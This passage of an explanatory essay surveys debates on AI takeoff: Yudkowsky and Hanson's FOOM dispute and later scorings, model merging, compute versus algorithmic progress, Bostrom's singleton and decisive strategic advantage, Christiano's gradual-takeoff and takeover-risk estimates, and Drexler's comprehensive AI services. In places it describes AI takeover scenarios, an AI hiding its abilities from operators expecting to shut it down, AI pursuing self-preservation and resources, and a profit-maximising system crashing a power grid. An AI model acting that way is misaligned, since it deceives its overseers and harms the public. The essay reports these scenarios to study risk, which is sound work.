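Hanson disliked the alternative just as strongly, calling it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby wasn't an example of this. Hanson answered that a baby is born with a lot of genetic information about which patterns to look for, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it things. An AI, he wrote, would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

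Both men were partly right about what came next. Developers build a large language model by training a fairly simple neural network to predict text, without entering facts by hand, which is close to what Hanson called fantasy. But the text is a large part of everything people have written down, so the model gets its abilities from the heritage Hanson said it would need.

### The 2023 scoring

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the LessWrong writer 1a3orn searched the whole debate for predictions on which there was now strong evidence. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether the following fifteen years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky.

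| Subject | Yudkowsky's expectation | Hanson's expectation | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Almost no chance of working well | A promising approach | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Brain emulation | AI comes first | Ems are slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky, but only weak evidence, as both gave very wide date ranges |
| Sharing content | Hard, even between AIs of one design | Easier as designs converge | Hanson, clearly |
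| Sharing algorithms | Improvements stay where someone makes them | Improvements spread | Hanson, clearly |
| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | A main source of progress | Hanson |
| Human content | A good architecture can do without most of it | Very important | Too unclear to call |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson's record was a little better, though a reader who gave Cyc enough weight might call it a draw.

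The verdict on computing is the easiest to defend. In the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Modern AI took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. In 1a3orn's view, its main advantage was that it ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network in a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in leading training runs doubled about every six months.

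On human content, Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days without seeing any human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. 1a3orn noted that language models such as GPT-4 were by far the most general AI systems of the time and depended heavily on human writing. Since then, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This is somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's view, but these models are still first trained on human text.

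1a3orn found one further claim, that progress would come from a few big insights, too vague to score. Yudkowsky had already said in September 2021, in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more computing power. 1a3orn searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple architectures would generalise broadly and found none. The gains from computing power also count against Yudkowsky, since he had expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware. He added that he could now imagine AI reaching somewhat beyond human level through scale alone, with no recursive self-improvement (AI making its own successors better).

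### What the critics disputed

The criterion is open to abuse. A year before the scoring, Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, had accused Yudkowsky of implying a forecasting record he did not have. In the comments, Zack_M_Davis pointed out that rationalising why events surprised your side less is not much harder than rationalising your views in the first place. A dated, specific prediction leaves less room for this, and Zack_M_Davis supplied one that language models have plainly falsified, Hanson's claim that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AIs able to use random human writings.

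Several of 1a3orn's commenters wanted to reverse the verdict on sharing content. 1a3orn had argued that developers routinely reuse parts of trained networks, and that averaging the numerical weights of two related image generators can produce a sensible blend. One commenter replied that exchanging knowledge between two language models was close to impossible, except by training one on the other's output. Another said that developers mostly throw old models away and train new ones from scratch, and that a follower of Hanson should find this very surprising.

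The dispute over algorithms was partly about what counts as an AI's source code. 1a3orn meant the architecture, and an improvement to a standard architecture helps everyone who uses it. A critic said a better comparison was the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store everything the model has learned. If one model learns to reason better, its weights change, and the same adjustments would be useless to a different network. Yudkowsky was writing about AIs that improve themselves, so the critic's reading may be closer to what he meant. But most progress so far has come from researchers changing architectures and training methods, and those changes do spread.

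One commenter argued that researchers' time, not computing power, had been the real bottleneck. If the recipe for a small GPT model were sent back to 2008, the commenter said, engineers could have it working within a year, but if they received today's chips without the recipe, they would need many years to reach GPT-3. 1a3orn replied that AlexNet had invented none of its main ingredients. By 1a3orn's figures, algorithms for the same image task became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. The thought experiment suggests that a working idea can be more useful than hardware to people who have neither. It is weaker evidence about how researchers find such ideas, since they found the ones in the GPT recipe partly by running large experiments.

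In Jotto999's comment thread, Paul Christiano gave a mixed verdict on Yudkowsky's predictions. He thought Yudkowsky had done unusually well in expecting general methods to beat field-specific engineering. But Yudkowsky had also expected a small group to find a far more efficient way to build AI, and Christiano thought this looked less and less likely as scale and engineering came to matter more than clever ideas. The LessWrong commenter habryka disagreed, recalling that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, Zack_M_Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. habryka accepted this as evidence against the small-team view and reported having moved away from it over the previous year, but still expected many small groups to stay close behind the leaders.

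### What can pass between models now

Research since 2023 offers evidence on whether AI systems can share content. The most direct way to share it is model merging, which combines the weights of several trained networks into one network that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), merging grew from a niche technique to a mainstream part of language model development in about two years.

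A common method starts with two copies of the same trained model. One developer trains the first copy further on computer code, and another trains the second on medical texts. Subtracting the original weights from each result leaves a list of the changes that each developer made, known as a task vector. Adding both vectors to the original gives

merged model = original + (code model − original) + (medical model − original).

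The result can often do both jobs, though the changes sometimes interfere with each other, and researchers have devised many ways to reduce this.

*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) points out, however, that most merging techniques assume the models share a backbone, or at least have weights arranged in compatible ways. Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in 2008, when he wrote that AIs built on one architecture by the same programmers might be able to share learned content with a fair amount of work. Merging also doesn't test his apple example, in which two AIs learned about apples separately, because merged models are usually copies of one model that had learned about apples before it was copied.

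Experiments on joining separately trained models are a better test. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* described work that connected a trained image model to a trained language model without changing either. The researchers needed only a linear map, which is about the simplest translation possible. The two models had learned from different kinds of data, but their representations of the world were similar enough for this to work. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that separate learners end up with mutually unintelligible thoughts. Transferring a new skill from one language model to another would still go far beyond this result.

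Distillation works between almost any two designs. A "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer trains a "student" model to give similar answers. This training doesn't use the teacher's weights, so the two models can have completely different internal designs. By 2023, hobbyists were using text written by GPT-4 to pass some of its behaviour on to versions of Llama, Meta's downloadable language model.

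Distillation partly supports each side. As Yudkowsky expected, the student model has to learn from examples rather than receive the teacher model's knowledge directly. But the examples contain the results of the teacher's learning, so the student can skip much of the work that produced them. The effect is closer to Hanson's economy, in which useful content moves from one developer to the next, whether or not the first developer wants it to.

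Hanson's prediction about architecture has held up best. Nearly all leading language models now use some form of the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and so do many image and speech systems. Because so many developers share the design, a published improvement can soon help most of them. Incompatible code, which Yudkowsky thought favored local takeoff, is much less of a barrier to sharing than it was in 2008.

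Secrecy is now one barrier to sharing between AI companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives three reasons why a leading company's advances might not reach its rivals. The company may have data that no one else has, it may keep its algorithms secret, or its methods may work only with its own combination of models, hardware and the software that lets the models act as agents. Rivals with less computing power would then catch up more slowly, but the paper predicts that they would still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared.

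### How much came from insights

Two recent analyses measured how much of the progress in language models came from computing power and how much from better methods. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They split the differences between models into four parts: the computing power used in training, progress shared by the whole field, advantages specific to one developer, and a remainder specific to the individual model.

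Computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The computing power behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress in methods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. The best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30% after correction for guessing, and the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. The researchers added up the contributions to this gain using the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On that scale, computing power added 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. Model-specific factors subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its computing power less efficiently by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 had by Meta's.

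Secret know-how mattered more among smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others for the same result. This is the best evidence here that some improvements stay with the developer that made them. But efficiency also differed among models from the same developer, by a factor of about 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A company with a reliable secret method should be able to use it every time, so some of the apparent effect of secret know-how may be due to specialisation or luck.

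The data have gaps. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of the computing power behind several large proprietary models, though leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become the most advanced models.

These results fit Hanson's view that progress comes mostly from vast resources and only modestly from new architecture. However, they cover only 2022 onward, starting five years after the Transformer appeared, so they can't show how much it contributed.

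In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the computing power used for it grew by about seven orders of magnitude. To find out where the efficiency came from, they trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 7.9. Most of the individual changes reduced it by less than a factor of two.

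The picture changed when they made the models larger. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design that it replaced, grew with computing power. To reach an easy target for predicting text, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer, and for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023, the researchers estimated these gains:

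| Change | Estimated saving in computing power at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All the smaller improvements together | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Together they contributed a little over ten doublings, about half of the twenty in Hanson's example, and the Transformer alone contributed more than eight. The comparison with Hanson's example is rough, because doubling efficiency is not the same as doubling ability. Even so, two insights contributed far more than the thousands of small improvements Hanson expected to matter most, at least in the part of the work the study covers.

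The estimate extrapolates far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model of 2023. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, a gap that many small, unmeasured improvements might explain. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, and they cite a September 2026 argument that recent progress in this stage of training has come mostly from data. If that is right, content matters more than their figures suggest.

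Even on these figures, a few deep insights did not produce the local lead that Yudkowsky expected from them. The inventors of both insights published their work, and competitors adopted it. Both insights also produced large gains only with enormous computing power, so some of what Mertens and colleagues credit to computing power may come from the combination of computing power and the insights. Large developers therefore gained far more from better algorithms than small ones did. Gundlach and colleagues add that an important idea may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. A team in a basement could have invented the Transformer, tested it on the computers it had, and seen little reason to think it was extraordinary.

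## How large a lead would one project need? Bostrom's singleton and Christiano's gradual takeoff

A developer that found something as valuable as the Transformer and kept it secret would get ahead of its rivals, but companies often do that without taking over the world. The local story requires a lead so large that nobody else can counter it. Nick Bostrom tried to work out when a project would have such a lead, and Paul Christiano later gave reasons to doubt that one would appear suddenly.

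### One agency at the top

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and who holds which land. It could be a machine or a dictator, but a democratic world republic would also qualify, and so might a world in which everyone held the same basic values. Many independent agents could pursue their own goals inside a singleton, as they do in a liberal democracy. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

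A singleton therefore doesn't require a local takeoff. A hundred AI firms could advance together, and their governments could then agree on a world authority to oversee them. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have kept organising on larger scales, from bands to nation states to international bodies.

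One of the routes he described does involve a local takeoff. An agency gets a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up. Better surveillance and other security technology might then keep the agency in power permanently.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom examined this route in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book treats an AI's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its ability, so Bostrom expected a takeoff to be explosive if one happened at all. He considered fast takeoffs lasting days or less, moderate ones lasting months or years, and slow ones lasting decades or centuries.

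A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. To judge whether the leading project would get one, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between rivals, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. In past races for strategic technologies, the lag was typically between a few months and a few years. For example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

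A takeoff lasting a few days would almost certainly be over before a second project had started its own. If takeoff lasted decades, many projects could go through it at the same time, and none would be likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could lead to either one dominant project or several competing ones.

A project with a decisive strategic advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to impose a world government. Bostrom suggested that people may hold back because they are content with less than everything, are unsure of winning, have to keep colleagues loyal, or fear the losses a conflict would bring. He thought these reasons would restrain an AI much less, since it might want as much as possible of whatever it valued and would not have to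 worry about disloyal colleagues.

If no one gains such an advantage, the result is a multipolar outcome, in which several powers or AI systems remain comparable in strength. Bostrom's account of this outcome drew on Hanson's work on software copies of human brains. An employer could copy a digital worker as easily as any other program, so wages would fall towards the cost of running one more copy, which could be far less than a person needs to live on. Owners of capital might become very rich, but Bostrom compared people who lived on wages to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s.

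He also thought a multipolar world might not last, because a later technological surge could put one power decisively ahead or the powers could merge by treaty.

### What a three-month lag is worth

Bostrom's argument depends on how the lag compares with the pace of progress, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader's capability starts at C and doubles every T months. After t months it is

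C × 2^(t/T).

A follower on the same path with a lag of L months now has the capability that the leader had L months ago, which is

C × 2^((t − L)/T).

Dividing the first by the second shows that the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). If the lag is three months, the factors are:

| Time for capability to double | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
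| One year | 0.25 | About 1.2 times |
| Three months | 1 | 2 times |
| One month | 3 | 8 times |
| One week | 13 | About 8,000 times |

The same three-month lead could therefore be an ordinary commercial one or an overwhelming one. This supports Yudkowsky's view, but it is also a problem for Hanson's. Hanson expected the world economy to eventually double every week to month, and at that pace the firms in his global takeoff would have to be much less than three months apart.

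The lag between projects might well shrink, depending on what speeds each project up. When capability doubles once a year, a project with a three-month lead is ahead by a factor of 1.2. If progress then accelerates until capability doubles every week, and each project's speed depends only on its own AI, the follower goes through the same acceleration three months after the leader. After three months of weekly doublings, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 8,000.

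Suppose instead that both projects rent the same AI tools and read the same research, and so speed up at the same time. The leader then stays ahead by a factor of only 1.2, and the lag shrinks from three months to less than two days. The takeoff is equally fast in both cases, but local in the first and global in the second. This is why the dispute over what AI developers can share matters so much for predicting who ends up in control.

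The formula is only an illustration. It assumes that the follower takes the same path as the leader at the same pace, but real followers can often catch up because they know the leader's result is possible, they can hire its staff, and its methods may leak. The formula also treats capability as a single number, though one project may be ahead in programming and behind in robotics. It also doesn't show how large a factor would be decisive, since being twice as good at AI research is very different from being able to defeat an army.

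### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano mainly objected to the idea that one project could reach the start of an explosive takeoff while the rest of the world still looked normal. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) used "fast takeoff" for a breakthrough within a small group, and "slow takeoff" for a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy or a large firm. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely.

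Christiano argued that building a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be very powerful, and would produce almost as much economic growth and military strength. By the time anyone could build the incredibly powerful AI, its predecessors would already have transformed the world.

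Investors have a strong incentive to make this happen. Suppose a project can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect enormous profits for six months. Similarly, he argued that if an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to get a fairly large military advantage, then used it to take the owner's assets.

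The name "slow takeoff" is a little misleading, because Christiano meant that AI would change the world a great deal before superintelligence arrived. A slow takeoff is also not necessarily global, since his definition allows the acceleration to happen inside one large firm. His argument counts heavily against a small team surprising everyone, but much less against a giant company taking an early lead and keeping it.

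Christiano proposed a test to distinguish the two views. If he was right, world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Similarly, it would double over eight years before it first doubled over two.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on the essay section by section, and he and Christiano then debated it in a chat room. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), they agree that powerful technologies have precursors but disagree about how much the precursors can do. Yudkowsky said that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first working aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also said that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

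His main example was the chimpanzee, which he thought had at least 95% of the brain technology of a human but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Christiano had anticipated this in his essay, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent tools, so a small change to their brains could release a lot of ability that had never been of much use to them. But AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, and would take such an easy gain as soon as they could.

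In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, its sales jump overnight. This could only happen at a company strangely uninterested in profit.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected for engineering ability either. It selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain could also build nuclear power plants. A small change to a brain can therefore produce a huge increase in generality, regardless of the designer's aim. This is good evidence that such changes exist, but weaker evidence that thousands of well-paid researchers would miss every smaller step on the way to one.

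Christiano and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre stage could last only a month, or even an hour. He compared this to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001.

Christiano preferred to measure the speed of the whole research effort, including people and machines. At some point, AI would make the entire field progress twice as fast. The next doubling might take another six months, the one after that three months, and so on. He thought AI should overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its own ability in ten seconds.

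Alexander found this more plausible, because an assistant can do much of the work in a laboratory without being able to do all of it. But a takeoff could begin gradually enough to pass Christiano's test and still end extremely quickly. As in Yudkowsky's example of the chip engineers, doublings that each take half as long as the last would all fit into a short period, here a single year.

### Why GDP might miss it

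Yudkowsky also thought gross domestic product was a poor measure of AI progress. Even if an AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, a company still has to wait for permission to sell it. Perfect translation software would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. An AI that expected its operators to shut it down might also hide its abilities until it no longer needed their permission. In these cases, the technology could improve smoothly while the economy barely changed.

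Christiano thought there was plenty of room for growth in factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors, and doubted that every country would refuse to build them. He expected investment in AI and its hardware to reach trillions of dollars, mostly in the hope of future profits. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which Yudkowsky thought would be hard.

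Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling its AI chips for about ten times what they cost to make. He expected competitors such as Google to erode that margin, and he predicted that Nvidia's shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world in 2024. A chip company is not an AI project, but the case shows that a leader can stay ahead for years even when the profits from catching up are obvious to everyone.

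Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on further bets. As Alexander put it, Christiano believed that everything would grow at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky believed the same "until we suddenly die". In early 2022 they did find a disagreement, when Yudkowsky gave AI better odds than Christiano did of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That counts in Yudkowsky's favor, but only slightly, since Alexander struggled to see how the bet was connected to takeoff speeds.

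### What has happened to world output

By the end of 2026, neither doubling in Christiano's test had happened or appeared close. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and in October the International Monetary Fund expected it to grow by 3.1% in 2026.

| World output | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| Doubles in about 23 years | 3.1%, the forecast for 2026 |
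| Doubles in eight years | About 9% |
| Doubles in four years | About 19% |
| Doubles in one year | 100% |

These figures show that AI has not yet transformed the economy in the way Christiano expected it to before superintelligence, but they don't settle the test, which is about which doubling comes first. The investment boom he predicted is well under way, however. The IMF thought the boom was offsetting the damage from high oil and gas prices caused by the war in Iran, so AI's contribution to growth is probably larger than the total growth figure suggests.

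The economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that AI capabilities can explode without a similar explosion in output. They believe the explosion in capabilities is already happening, but consider annual growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Many people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to roughly 10% to 15% a year, and one of the company's researchers has advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

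If Moll and Imas are right, world output is a poor guide to a takeoff in capabilities. That would partly support Yudkowsky, who argued that AI could become very powerful before it had much effect on GDP. It would not support his claim that capabilities would jump, because a smooth but rapid rise in what AI can do, combined with slow adoption, would produce the same growth figures.

### A gradualist's warning

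Alexander quoted a commenter, Raemon, who found Christiano's scenario "potentially more frightening" than a sudden takeoff. In a gradual takeoff, the strategic situation keeps changing, so a plan may be out of date by the time anyone can carry it out. Alexander also reported that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In November 2026 Christiano gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds within three years were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

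In *Paul Christiano* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano about the coming year. Christiano said the risk of a takeover was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without taking precautions that would slow them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three on the current path.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the future Christiano thought most likely in 2018. If superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and world output doubled within the following year, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first, and his prediction would have failed his own test. If superintelligence took longer to affect output, as Moll and Imas would expect, it would still have arrived while the world economy was growing at an ordinary rate, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky described.

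Christiano described the mechanism behind the warning in 2021. His main short-term worry is that AI is automating AI research, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of research labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have outlined much the same picture in 2016, apart from the timing. But Christiano now sees "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth.

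Christiano's proposed response also depends on the size of the lead. A developer that is well ahead could slow down to make its AI safer, but only if rivals can't steal its work in the meantime. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thought would take months, perhaps a year. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. A thief who copied a finished model could reduce a lag of months to almost nothing, however fast the leader had been moving.

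## Drexler's proposal: general intelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone would need to build the overwhelmingly powerful AI whose consequences Bostrom and Christiano had described. He wrote the 200-page report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his model, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general intelligence consists of a growing set of AI services, including one that develops new services.

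Drexler (2019) condensed the argument into a few questions and answers in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January. AI systems come from research and development, and they provide services by performing tasks. Research and development is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating those tasks leads to recursive improvement of the technology, which leads to services for every task people want done.

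The full report is much harder to read. Scott Alexander was glad to have it, but complained in *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that its claims "start sounding the same after a while". This is partly because the report began as a series of Google Docs on overlapping topics, which Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018.

### Recursive improvement without a self-improving machine

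Drexler accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

He thought this had already begun. By 2017, researchers were using AI to search for better neural network designs. People still had to decide which kinds of design the search would cover, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Even so, automation could make it much faster to build and test whatever people thought of. (AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading developers.)

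Unlike Yudkowsky, Drexler expected many specialized systems to improve AI technology together, rather than one system improving itself. Inventing a training method, writing a benchmark and designing a chip are different jobs, and none of them requires an expert in everything. One system might find a better training method, which developers use to train a second system to design chips, and those chips then run the next search for training methods. This loop resembles the one in Hanson's UberTool, except that no single company has to keep all the tools.

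Drexler argued that a single self-improving AI would not be a simpler option, because drawing a boundary around a system doesn't simplify what is inside it. Such an AI would have to contain everything that AI research involves, and its makers would also have to fit all of that into one agent.

Drexler also argued that developers could use AI to speed up their ordinary research, in the open, before anyone had an AI able to seize control. In the usual runaway story, an AI becomes good at AI development before it becomes good at everything else, including taking over the world, and its developers would already have experience with slightly weaker versions. But they would need enough time between the two stages to reorganise their work around the new skill. They might not have it if an AI went from competent programmer to superintelligence in a week, as Yudkowsky thought possible.

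Drexler's argument depends partly on distinguishing learning from competence. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts intelligent because of what they can already do. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Learning and competence normally go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them when they train a system, stop its learning, test it and release copies.

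Self-driving cars show why developers pool data from their products. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour, a car that learned alone would gain one hour of experience, while a developer that pools the data gains 100,000 hours. The developer can then train one improved driving program and spread the cost over the whole fleet. Drexler concluded that most improvement would happen at a development centre rather than inside the product, so a self-modifying machine was a poor default picture of how AI improves.

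### What makes something a service

A service, in Drexler's sense, performs a task by delivering a bounded result with bounded resources and time. His favourite example is translation, where the job ends once the text has been put into another language. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry, psychology and engineering, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

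Drexler was responding to Bostrom, who had argued that an AI with any of a wide range of final goals would also pursue certain other goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Drexler pointed out that this argument concerns goals about the future. A system whose only task is to process the current sentence gains nothing from a bigger power supply next year, however intelligent it is.

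Drexler added that optimising a system for a task narrows what it can do well. If developers reward a translator for quality and low cost, any computing power it uses for something else counts against it. Such components, he wrote, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published a summary of the report in January 2019, compared this to designing vehicles. Engineers who optimise for speed get a racing car and those who optimise for carrying passengers get a bus, but neither group gets a vehicle that is good at everything.

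In Drexler's model, generality comes from the service of making new services. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). He avoided the term AGI because people tend to take it to mean an agent.

For this to work, something has to match each request to the right service. Drexler suggested doing this with vectors, which are lists of numbers that place similar things close together. Software can describe both the task, *a*, and each available service, *b*, as a vector, and then compare their directions:

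similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. In a made-up example with only two numbers per vector, a task might be (0.8, 0.6), one service (0.6, 0.8) and another (−0.6, 0.8). The first service scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the task goes to the first. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers per vector. The online retailer Alibaba was already using the method to recommend products from a catalogue of billions of items.

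If no service scores well, the request goes to a development service, which builds new ones. The first customer has to wait, because training a new service takes data and computing power. After that, anyone with a similar task can use it. Drexler pictured services as tiles covering a floor, with the development service filling in the gaps.

### From a request to a finished design

Translation is an easy case, because nobody thinks of a translator as having plans. Drexler's example of engineering design is harder, because a design system needs the abilities that worried Bostrom: it has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people.

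Suppose a farming cooperative wants a solar-powered water pump. (The pump is an invented case, but the stages are Drexler's.)

1. A conversational service discusses the pump with the farmers, using words and sketches, and produces an informal description.
2. A second service turns the description into a technical specification, with a flow rate, a price limit and a list of materials. It goes back to the farmers when something is unclear.
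3. Design services propose pumps, simulate them, score them against the specification and try again.
4. A shared library stores the useful parts of the design, so that later projects can start from them.
5. Other services check the design, compare it with competing ones and report possible failures. The farmers then choose.
6. Once the pumps are running, developers use data from them to upgrade the design services.

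None of these services has the job of improving itself or steering the world's future. Human engineers organise their work in much the same way. Involving the farmers doesn't slow the project, because finding out what they want is part of designing the pump.

A critic could reply that one general AI might do all six jobs more smoothly. Drexler answered that it would still have to do them: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." That is true, but it shows only that a set of services could do the work, not that it would do so better or more cheaply. Companies decide what to build based on quality and cost.

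### What Drexler conceded

In Drexler's model, agents are useful products, like any other service, but they do not drive progress. He also thought that people would probably build self-modifying general agents "unless actively prevented", because so many people wanted to. He expected this to happen in a world that already had superintelligent services, including ones for security.

One early reader asked why there would be any such interval, since anyone with access to superintelligent services could use them to build a general agent straight away, perhaps hoping to take over the world before others had prepared. Shah guessed that Drexler would say such an agent could not do much that the existing services couldn't. But the reader noted that Drexler had written a chapter on defending the world against these agents, which suggests he thought they would be a special threat.

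Drexler also warned that services could help criminals and hostile governments, and could disrupt employment, privacy and military security. They could please people while harming them, as addictive games already do. Several services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he called for more research on when this happens. He was most pessimistic about people who deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible. He imagined such a system, with full access to the internet, betting on a fall in prices and then crashing a power grid.

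Drexler called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He argued that AI development already produces services and will continue to do so, all the way to superintelligence, and he recommended that developers stick to this pattern because it is safer. He thought it fortunate that the prediction and the recommendation agreed, since developers are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that doesn't slow them down. If developers turn to general agents instead, the prediction will be wrong, but the recommendation might still be good advice.

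### Would competition turn services into agents?

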